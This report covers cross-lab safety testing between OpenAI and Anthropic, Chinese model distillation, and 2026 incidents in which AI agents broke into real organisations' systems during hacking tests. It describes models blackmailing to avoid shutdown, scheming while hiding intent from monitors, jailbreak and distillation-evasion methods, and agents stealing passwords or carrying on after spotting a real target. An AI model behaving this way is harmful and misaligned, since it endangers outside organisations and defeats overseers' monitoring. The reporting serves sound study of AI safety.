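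Anthropic also reused fictional scenarios from its earlier research. In one, a model that is about to be shut down can threaten to reveal an executive's affair. o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. The researchers had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so their figures can't be compared with those for the other models.

In a test where models had to finish an ordinary job while secretly carrying out a harmful one, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their own software, which didn't preserve the models' reasoning between turns.

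### What OpenAI found in Claude

OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. Claude was most vulnerable to questions phrased in the past tense. Asked about the best tactics for promoting racism "in the past", both Claude models answered with a list and an educational disclaimer, while o3 and o4-mini refused. Prompts padded with many examples, the kind of attack Anthropic had disclosed to competitors in 2024, mostly failed against Claude.

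The automatic grader scored Claude slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of this gap came from grading errors. For example, when a landlord asked for a polite way to hide discrimination against tenants, Claude Opus 4 replied with lawful selection criteria and fair housing duties, which the grader counted as a failure. OpenAI had no commercial reason to correct a score in its rival's favour, which makes the correction more believable.

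In another test, each model had instructions to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer. Six of the seven models were fooled by a calm message from a supposed fellow tutor who asked to see the full solution so they could evaluate the teaching. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better on this test than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, although reasoning usually helped.

Claude was strong at following the system prompt when a user pushed against it, and slightly better than o3. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret.

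The companies' models differed most when they had to answer factual questions without searching the web. Claude refused up to 70% of the time. On questions about music and entertainment, Sonnet 4 refused 81% and got a quarter of the rest right, while Opus 4 refused 62% and got half of the rest right. Out of 100 such questions, Sonnet 4 would get about 5 right and 14 wrong, and Opus 4 would get about 19 right and 19 wrong.

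| | Refused | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | about 5 | about 14 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 62 | 19 | 19 |

OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they produced more right answers and more invented ones than the Claude models. The Claude models avoided many errors by declining to answer more often, but when they did answer, their ratio of right to wrong answers across all subjects was about the same as o3's.

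OpenAI ran its scheming tests, designed with the research group Apollo Research, 100 times in each of 13 simulated tasks. In one, a model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising not to use it, and the testers checked whether it kept the promise. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least, and the two companies' models hardly differed overall. OpenAI noticed that o3 usually stated openly in its reasoning that it planned to lie, while Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid such words even as it misled the user, which would make Claude Opus 4 harder to monitor. Some models worked out that they were being tested, so their behaviour may not show what they would do elsewhere.

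### Why the scores don't rank the companies

Each company had built many of its tests around the faults of its own models. Because OpenAI's staff had found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking OpenAI's models, they expected Claude to do well on them. Anthropic had written its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known problems in mind. Such tests can make a rival's model look safer than it is, because the testers haven't searched as hard for its weaknesses.

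A tester's unfamiliarity with a rival's model can also make that model look worse. Anthropic's software passed instructions for using tools as plain text, a format Anthropic had designed for Claude, instead of through OpenAI's mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations, often by announcing an action and then stopping. The software couldn't run o3-pro, OpenAI's top reasoning model.

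Anthropic's methods gave conflicting results for o3. It did better than Claude Opus 4 on misuse when tested by the main auditor, but showed no advantage over the Claude 4 models when a simpler auditor tried to get any harmful answer in 50 sessions per model. Both companies warn against exact comparisons. heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* also found the two sets of tests so different that their results were hard to summarise.

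### What a rival's tests add to a jailbreak notice

A company that tests a rival's model brings its own ideas about what might go wrong, while a jailbreak notice describes an attack that someone has already found. The tests can also cover faults that need no attacker, such as a model encouraging a delusion. Bowman and colleagues argue that there are too many possible scenarios for one research team to explore. OpenAI says Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing and quasi-spiritual conversation covered areas outside OpenAI's usual priorities.

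The reports offer only modest evidence that the exercise uncovered a serious flaw the developer didn't know about. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes finding such gaps as its aim. OpenAI says the weaknesses Anthropic found in its models generally matched its existing research priorities. Anthropic says it learned about limitations in Claude but doesn't identify one that its own tests had missed.

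Much of the work could also have been done without an agreement. Anthropic's earlier blackmail research had covered 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Cooperating let the testers use looser filters and discuss the results. The companies exchanged findings before publication to avoid major misunderstandings, but readers can't tell whether either company softened anything at that stage.

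Neither company gave the other access to its unreleased models, training data or training methods. A tester could see that GPT-4.1 complied with a dangerous request, but not which part of its training caused this. The reports also did not cover OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5, which was unavailable during the tests but launched three weeks before the reports appeared. According to NIST, the US standards agency, American and British government institutes had already tested an unreleased OpenAI model, o1, and given the company their findings before the model's release in December 2024.

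The reports also don't estimate how likely the simulated situations were to occur in real life, or how much a model would have helped a real attacker. Anthropic removed the working details from its published examples, including GPT-4.1's explanation of how to weaponize anthrax.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI says GPT-5 improved substantially on sycophancy, hallucination and resistance to misuse. It credits part of the improvement on misuse to safe completions, a new training technique. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4 significantly in resisting misuse and moderately in avoiding sycophancy, and that changes to its system prompts should reduce sycophancy further.

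Neither company says the exercise caused these improvements. Anthropic's findings probably had little influence on GPT-5, because it came out about a month after testing ended and OpenAI was already working on the same problems. The exercise had a clearer effect on the companies' tests. Anthropic says the work helped it improve its tools, and OpenAI used it to re-examine some of its evaluations.

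### Attempts to repeat or widen the exercise

When the reports came out, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called on AI developers to test their rivals' models (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic were less eager. They expected such exercises to remain a small part of the company's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. They thought it would be easier to publish the tests and let everyone use them. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models.

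On 21 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a more formal arrangement. SBS's Korean account of the story, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, says lawyers worked on a binding agreement early in the year. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and agreed not to keep the other's data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal excluded unreleased models, so it would not have closed the largest gap in the 2025 tests.

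The Information's source didn't know whether the companies had completed the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) describes the talks as continuing, but is based on the same report. As of mid-November 2026, neither company is known to have published a second round of results.

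Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wanted rival developers to test each other's models before release. In July 2026 he suggested giving competitors a week or two of early access and holding a call between the leading companies every few weeks, Fortune reported. He repeated the proposal at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September. According to ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026), he wanted to include his own company, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" of the main Chinese developers. Musk compared the present system to students marking their own homework. He conceded that review by competitors might be imperfect and said his rivals had not accepted the plan, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*.

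Giving rivals access to a model before its release would let them find flaws before the public could exploit them. It would also reveal the developer's progress, as reporting a capability of concern does, and a competitor could raise a dubious warning to delay the launch. The work would also grow quickly as companies joined, since eight companies each testing the other seven would require 56 sets of tests per round. The 2025 exercise had only two sets, but it took more than a week or two, and Anthropic considered it a heavy investment.

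By late 2026 the companies were turning to outsiders who don't sell competing models. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded body to test models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted evaluators to work inside each company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Apollo will be able to examine training data and some unreleased models, which Anthropic could not do when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025.

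Embedded evaluators have less reason than a competitor to exploit what they see, but they may depend more on the company they examine. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already had a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

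## Sharing evidence of model copying, 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with permission in 2025. In February 2026, both accused Chinese developers of secretly querying their models and using the answers to build competing products. By April, the two companies and Google were reportedly pooling evidence of the suspected copying through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF).

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and some let customers do it for approved purposes. In adversarial distillation, a developer distills another company's model, in violation of that company's terms, to copy the model's abilities.

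### How a developer copies a model

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing faulty programs. It buys access to a US model from a reseller that controls thousands of accounts opened under false names. It writes 50,000 programming problems, many of them variations on one template, and spreads them across the accounts. It discards the answers that don't work and trains its own model to give answers similar to the rest. It never obtains the US model itself, so it still needs a reasonably good model of its own and the computing power to train it.

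A model's reasoning is especially useful as training material, but US developers usually hide most of it, so copiers look for indirect ways to get it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. A copier can also have its own model attempt a problem many times, use the stronger model to grade the attempts, and reward the best ones in training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that people also use all these methods for harmless purposes, which makes copying hard to detect.

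### Why each company sees only part of a campaign

If 600 accounts send 60,000 versions of one question in a month, divided equally between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each company receives 20,000 questions from 200 accounts. Each account sends about three a day, which looks like ordinary use. If Anthropic discovers that 30 of its accounts share two payment cards and tells the other two companies, they can search for the same cards and then for accounts that behave similarly.

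CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, sorts the traces into four kinds.

| Trace | What another company could look for | How a copier hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Many versions of the same task | Spreads them over several companies |
| Identity | Shared email addresses, cards or API keys | Buys accounts in other people's names |
| Network | Internet addresses and relay servers | Changes servers often, uses home connections |
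| Behaviour | Accounts active at the same times, or switching together to a new model | Mixes in ordinary customers' requests |

The prompts are hardest to hide, because the model has to receive a prompt to answer it. But the model's developer may not receive it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the prompt goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' prompts and the model's answers with the companies that make the models. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass requests to many companies' models, can also hide who the customer is.

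CNAS suggests that companies exchange hashes of suspicious prompts, so that they can find matches without reading each other's customers' conversations. But copiers vary their prompts, and changing even one word completely changes an ordinary hash. Companies would therefore need to use a hash that can match similar texts, or hash only the part of the prompt template that stays the same.

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that were banned. CNAS found that CloseAI, a company that resells access to US models, lists the cost of bans among its normal business expenses.

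### The accusations of February 2026

In early 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly investigated whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek had taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models to build its reasoning model, R1. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee that studies competition with China. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on US developers' work and of using new methods to avoid detection. OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid their origin, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News.

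Anthropic went further on 23 February, naming DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers, politically safe replies | Shared payment methods and timing, request data traced to particular researchers |
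| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. The CNAS paper cites an estimate that all the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, and says that even a third of this would exceed, by "orders of magnitude", the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples thought to have gone into R1. A third would be only 8 to 21 times as large. If the exchanges were of similar length, DeepSeek's share was between 1.4 billion and 3.6 billion tokens, which is less than R1's examples. MiniMax's share would have been well over 100 billion.

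Anthropic detected MiniMax's copying before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Another company that knew about this could look for groups of accounts that switch to a new model just as quickly.

Anthropic's post contains no account names, internet addresses or request data, so outsiders can't check its attributions. Anthropic said that in some cases "industry partners" had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms, and that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud companies and the authorities. Anthropic and its partners had therefore begun comparing some evidence by February, though the post names no partner and does not mention the FMF.

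### What OpenAI confirmed in April

Bloomberg reported on 6 April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the FMF to detect copying. The Hindustan Times carried the full account, which draws on several kinds of sources.

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI shares information on adversarial distillation through the FMF | OpenAI |
| Anthropic and Google do so too | People familiar with the matter |
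| Doubts about antitrust law limit what the companies share | People familiar with the matter |
| Copying costs US developers billions of dollars in annual profit | One unnamed person, describing estimates by US officials |

Anthropic, Google and the FMF declined to comment. Anthropic's February statement makes its involvement likely, but the evidence for Google's part in the FMF exchange comes from the unnamed sources. Google had said publicly that attempts to copy its models were increasing, and CNAS says Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming who was behind it.

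Later accounts made Bloomberg's report sound firmer than it was. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, another Washington think tank, said the three companies had "announced plans" to share information and to report publicly on what they found. Bloomberg did not mention a joint announcement or a promise to publish findings.

### Replies and later results

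Moonshot's public denial concerned a later model, Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3, as SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Such changes don't rule out distillation, since a company can change its architecture and also train on a rival's answers. But if Kratsios meant the public version of Fable 5, it had been available to customers for only about 18 days before K3 came out, because Anthropic had suspended it for most of June, so Moonshot would have had to use its answers late in K3's training.

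China's Commerce Ministry replied on 27 July that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence" and any legal basis. It also said, without giving examples, that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to the translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.AI), about twelve times its February figure. The increase may reflect more copying or better detection by Anthropic, perhaps with other companies' help. Anthropic said it had disrupted the campaigns. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

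The best evidence that these defences worked comes from people close to the Chinese companies. One told Reuters that better protection against distillation was partly why Zhipu missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5. Reuters also reported that such protection had slowed Moonshot (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). It isn't clear from these accounts whether warnings between US companies made any difference. Anthropic had also built its own detection tools and tightened the checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers had often exploited.

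The US government's response has been easier to see. In a memo on 23 April, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" copying, and CNAS says the memo committed the government to sharing information with US developers. The day before, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against the practice. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies whose copying amounted to theft. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of powerful US chips in overseas data centres. It may slow their training, but it doesn't forbid distillation.

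### Safety or revenue

The companies argue that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. A copier that collects Claude's solutions to programming problems has no reason to collect its refusals to write malware. If the copier releases an open-weight model, criminals can run it where no company can watch them or close their accounts. The FMF's Chris Meserole told Congress in June that efforts to protect critical US infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with adversarial distillation (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

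This argument is strongest for abilities such as advanced hacking, which a model can learn partly from programming examples. It fits the cases made public so far less well. Anthropic says copied models are "unlikely" to keep the original's safeguards, but its February post includes no safety tests of the three Chinese companies' models. Developers who copy a model can also add their own safeguards. CNAS explains that to measure how much copying had helped a Chinese model, researchers would have to train it twice, with and without the copied data, and they have neither the data nor the original model. Bloomberg noted in April that US companies had not shown how far Chinese progress depended on copying.

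Some FMF members also sell access to the accused companies' models. CNAS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud platforms. This doesn't disprove the safety argument, because a cloud company can add its own filters, but it suggests that the three cloud companies don't consider the models too dangerous to sell.

Critics see the campaign against copying as an attempt to hold back cheaper competitors. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the FMF exchange as part of a wider US effort to control technology, driven by unease about China's open models. The US companies have a clear commercial motive. Bloomberg reported that they feared imitations would undercut their prices and take their customers.

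Critics are also right that distillation is common. Stanford University's Alpaca model was an early example (The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the method was widely used in industry, but noted that it was not illegal and was also common elsewhere (Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). The US companies object to distillation without permission and the use of false accounts. At talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

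The definition of adversarial copying affects how convincing the safety case is. CNAS counts copying as adversarial only if it benefits a foreign adversary. A US start-up that copied Claude through false accounts and removed every safeguard would fall outside that definition, although its model could be just as useful to criminals as a foreign copy. The FMF's brief doesn't limit the term to foreign companies, so it avoids this problem.

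### Whether the exchange fits the FMF agreement

The FMF agreement's definition of a threat includes unauthorised access, so it covers a developer that uses false accounts to get around a ban on its country. The agreement's limit to serious public dangers is harder to apply. Copying a model's hacking skills is more clearly a serious public danger than copying its pleasant writing style, although a developer may use the same accounts for both.

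The permitted uses cover most of what the companies would do with the information, such as searching for a copier's addresses. Companies might be tempted to ignore the limit to safety purposes, though, because a list of what copiers ask for also shows which of a rival's abilities are most valuable. If Anthropic reported that a copier had suddenly started asking about spreadsheets, OpenAI's product team would have a sign that Claude's spreadsheet abilities are valuable.

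None of the nine permitted uses clearly covers asking the government to punish a competitor. In a February post, Anthropic argued that the copying it had found strengthened the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. Anthropic could make that argument from its own records. If it used another member's evidence, it would have to show that doing so served safety and not just its own market position.

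The FMF has said little about how it makes these distinctions. Its brief on distillation, published the same day as Anthropic's accusations, explains the methods and dangers but doesn't say that members were exchanging evidence. Its reports on information sharing in February and May 2026 don't mention distillation.

### Why companies may share this more readily

A warning about copying, unlike one about fraud, can benefit the company that sends it by weakening a competitor. In the earlier example of developers A and B, A loses 1 point by sending a warning and B gains 3. Suppose the warning is about a company that copies both developers' models. If B blocks that company, the copier has less to train on and A faces a weaker competitor. If that is worth 2 points to A, A ends up 1 point ahead even if B never sends a warning in return.

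A developer whose model is being copied needs its rivals' help. If it alone blocks the copier, the copier can put the same questions to a rival's model and may get answers nearly as good. Reporting copying is also less embarrassing than reporting a jailbreak, because it suggests to customers that the model is worth copying. Anthropic, for example, said the copying campaigns had targeted Claude's "most differentiated capabilities".

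The public record fits this explanation but can't prove it, since the companies may share just as much about jailbreaks in private. OpenAI confirmed the exchange on copying, and Anthropic named the companies it accused and counted their requests. By contrast, the FMF has not described any jailbreak that one member helped another fix. The exchange on copying still has gaps. Elon Musk's xAI was not an FMF member when CNAS published its paper in June, although Yusuf Mahmood had told Congress in April that xAI, too, had accused Chinese companies of distilling its models.

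## Agent break-ins during tests in 2026 and what companies told each other

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and its rivals had to decide what to tell each other about break-ins by their own AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all entered outside organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. In such a test, an agent attacks a simulated network that usually has no open connection to the internet, but these agents got online and reached real systems. When the companies share information about model copying, by contrast, the evidence is against other companies.

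### How the news spread

Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and data, first publicly reported a break-in on 16 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

Anthropic began to search its records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI's announcement prompted the search, which covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the search, and by the second day it had found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. In the worst case, Claude obtained passwords and accessed several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic could contact only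 two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

OpenAI's disclosure therefore led directly to Anthropic's discovery. Hugging Face had blamed an AI agent in its notice five days earlier, but that notice had not had the same effect. Only OpenAI could add that the agent had come from a safety test much like those other developers ran, which was the fact that mattered most to them.

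All three of Anthropic's cases happened in tests set up by Irregular, an Israeli security firm that also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic told Irregular on Monday 27 July. Two days later, according to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during one of its tests. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* says that by the end of July Irregular had informed all the developers concerned.

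A finding by Anthropic thus reached a rival within two days, through a shared supplier. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents at other companies. OpenAI doesn't say whether Irregular named those companies, or whether it shared this information before Anthropic went public on 30 July.

Neither OpenAI's July account nor Anthropic's mentions a private warning to a competing developer. OpenAI describes contacts with Hugging Face, outside advisers and the maker of software in which its models had found flaws. Anthropic lists contacts with Irregular, the three organisations and a public software registry, to which it sent indicators. Neither account mentions the Frontier Model Forum agreement, under which members may exchange findings about dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI could have warned a competitor without reporting it, but Anthropic says the public announcement prompted its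 search, which makes an earlier private warning to Anthropic unlikely.

### How long each company took

The table lists the four best-known cases and OpenAI's second case, which Irregular found. The delay is the time from the day the developer learned of the break-in to its first public statement, except in the first row.

| Case | Break-in | Developer learned of it | Developer's public statement | Who disclosed first | Delay |
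|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July, up to the 13th | By 21 July | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | 8 days after 13 July |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | 6 days |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI | 6 days |
| Meta, Irregular's test | | Late July | 5 August | Probably The Information | 5 to 9 days |
| Google, Irregular's test | May | Late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal | About 7 weeks |

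Two cells are empty because the accounts conflict. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents at Irregular to May, but Anthropic dates its earliest to April. The ranges for Meta and Google are based on the assumption that Irregular told them between 27 July, when it heard from Anthropic, and the end of July.

Press reports seem to have forced two of the disclosures. Mann's exclusive for The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, relied on unnamed sources. Meta then said it was investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google had known about its case for about seven weeks but confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal reported it.

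On 23 September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that in June an OpenAI agent had entered a government website for health insurance statistics, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). In November, CNA carried a Reuters report that companies had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

Most of the delay in sharing information about the break-ins at Irregular came before anyone had detected them, when an agreement to share warnings couldn't have helped. Anthropic published six days after finding its cases, but it had taken about three months to notice the first. If Anthropic or Irregular had spotted the open internet connection in April, Irregular might have closed it before Google's models took the test in May.

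OpenAI had early signs of trouble. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw models reaching the open internet from a test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to agents using an improvised message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI made its public announcement 24 days later.

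In June, OpenAI could have given its rivals a very short but useful warning that its agents had got online from a supposedly closed test and that other developers should check their own records. It would not have had to name a victim or reveal a method of attack. Anthropic took only two days to find its cases once it looked, so with a warning it might have found some of them more than three weeks earlier. That would have been too late to prevent the break-ins of April and May, but the victims could have changed their stolen passwords sooner. OpenAI might also have looked harder at its own test before the attack on Hugging Face.

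### The testing firm that all four used

AI developers hire Irregular, which had about 35 employees in the summer of 2026, to find out how dangerous a model's hacking skills are before release. It typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations.

For one of these tests, Irregular invented a company whose name happened to match a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says models from several customers attacked the real site, believing it was part of the exercise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe a similar mix-up. Agents from competing developers may therefore have attacked the same organisation, and Irregular was better placed than any of its customers to see the connection.

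Such incidents were also rare. Anthropic found six runs that led to a break-in among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate below one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations and says the problems usually began hundreds of steps into a run. A developer that found one strange run might dismiss it as a fluke, but similar runs by four companies' models would suggest a fault in the test.

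Irregular was quick to warn companies privately once it knew about the fault, but it was much less open with the public. In early August, The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reported that Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Later that month, Irregular said it had timed its own report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google, which Irregular had told in late July, had not yet commented publicly.

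Irregular may owe its customers confidentiality, and it depends on them for business, but its silence left the rest of the industry with an incomplete picture. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular treated several break-ins as a single incident because they had one cause (The Record, *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*). He also complained that outside readers could not check anything in its report. Irregular's customers mainly needed to know the cause to fix it. Other developers would also have wanted to know how many models had attacked real systems and whether they stopped when they detected their mistake.

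Constantin draws a more reassuring conclusion from the shared cause. She argues that one badly configured test is a problem with a supplier, not evidence about the models, as four developers losing control of them would be. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, similarly blamed human error and time pressure in November, and said the fix took less than a day (Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*). But the models' behaviour still mattered, because one of Anthropic's models stopped after identifying its target as real, while an older one carried on. Other developers could have checked their own models for the same difference.

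A testing firm can warn only its customers, and only about its own tests. The attack on Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, so Irregular had nothing to report. Like Irregular, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported what it found after a separate test. It detected suspicious activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August that two of the 19 events it had found involved an OpenAI model. The rest involved another developer's models. In one case, OpenAI's agent broke the rules with the help of an access key that the other developer's agent had left in public view.

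Within days, the institute published a technical report that named the models, described each type of incident and gave the times of detection. As a government body, the institute has fewer commercial reasons than Irregular to let developers decide when the public finds out.

### Why a company's own failure is harder to share

Reporting a hacker's methods makes a developer look vigilant, but reporting a break-in by its own agent means admitting that it lost control of a test. A frank message to a competitor could also become evidence against the developer in a lawsuit. The organisations that the agents entered had not agreed to take part, and The Record points out that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws. It asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether any victims were considering legal action or the police had been in touch, and none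 answered.

Disclosure also brings questions from officials. Two days after Meta's statement, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) issued a letter questioning the company's containment of its models, its monitoring and its process for approving tests with weaker safeguards. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Such questions are reasonable, but company lawyers may see them as a reason to stay silent. Silence may sometimes be legal, since The Next Web notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. US officials were still developing national reporting standards in November.

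A pending share sale would make a company even more cautious. News of a break-in could lower the share price, and investors would object if a competitor learned of it first. None of the companies has publicly given this as a reason for delay, so its influence is a guess.

Admitting a break-in may harm a developer so much that sharing isn't worthwhile however patient the developer is, as in the earlier example of developers A and B. A trusted intermediary could reduce that harm by passing on the warning without naming the sender. Irregular was able to do this for its customers, but only because the fault was in its own test.

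OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had not been as fast as it would have liked because it had to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" and work with the affected organisations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. These are good reasons to delay a full account, but weaker ones for delaying a short warning, which OpenAI could have corrected later. Hugging Face published its first notice while it was still assessing the damage, and revised its findings on 27 and 30 July.

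Google said it had no need to announce its case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Its Gemini model had stopped by itself each time, but only after entering the three organisations' systems. Google says it notified the authorities and made sure the organisations knew. In its explanation, Google treats disclosure mainly as a duty to those who might be harmed, but other developers could have used the information to check their own tests even if Gemini had done no damage.

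Anthropic described all three cases but withheld most of the records of its models' actions to protect the victims, and promised to publish one of them with light redactions. Withholding the records made sense while one of the victims still didn't know about the break-in.

Competition can also encourage a company to speak. In its post, Anthropic listed several ways in which its incidents differed from OpenAI's. It wrote, for example, that Claude had used an open connection instead of breaking out, and that its newest model had stopped on its own. Irregular was already alerting other customers, so Anthropic also had reason to expect the story to come out anyway. Publishing first allowed it to present its own explanation before journalists or rivals did. The account is no less useful for that, and Anthropic included unflattering details, such as the older model's decision to continue. It later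 reported a fourth incident.

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* cites an Axios report that the two companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in ways that independent evaluators would find problematic. Many of these cases had not become public, and most are not known to have caused harm. Even a developer that wanted to share everything would have to choose which cases to report, because rivals could not read that many warnings. One workable rule, which would cover every case in the table, would be to report any case in which an agent enters a system whose owner has not agreed to the test.

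### What changed afterwards

The quickest response was to stop the tests. Irregular paused the affected evaluations, as Anthropic had already done with its own hacking tests. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack and tightened its internal controls, which it said would slow its research. After further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models until it had stronger safeguards.

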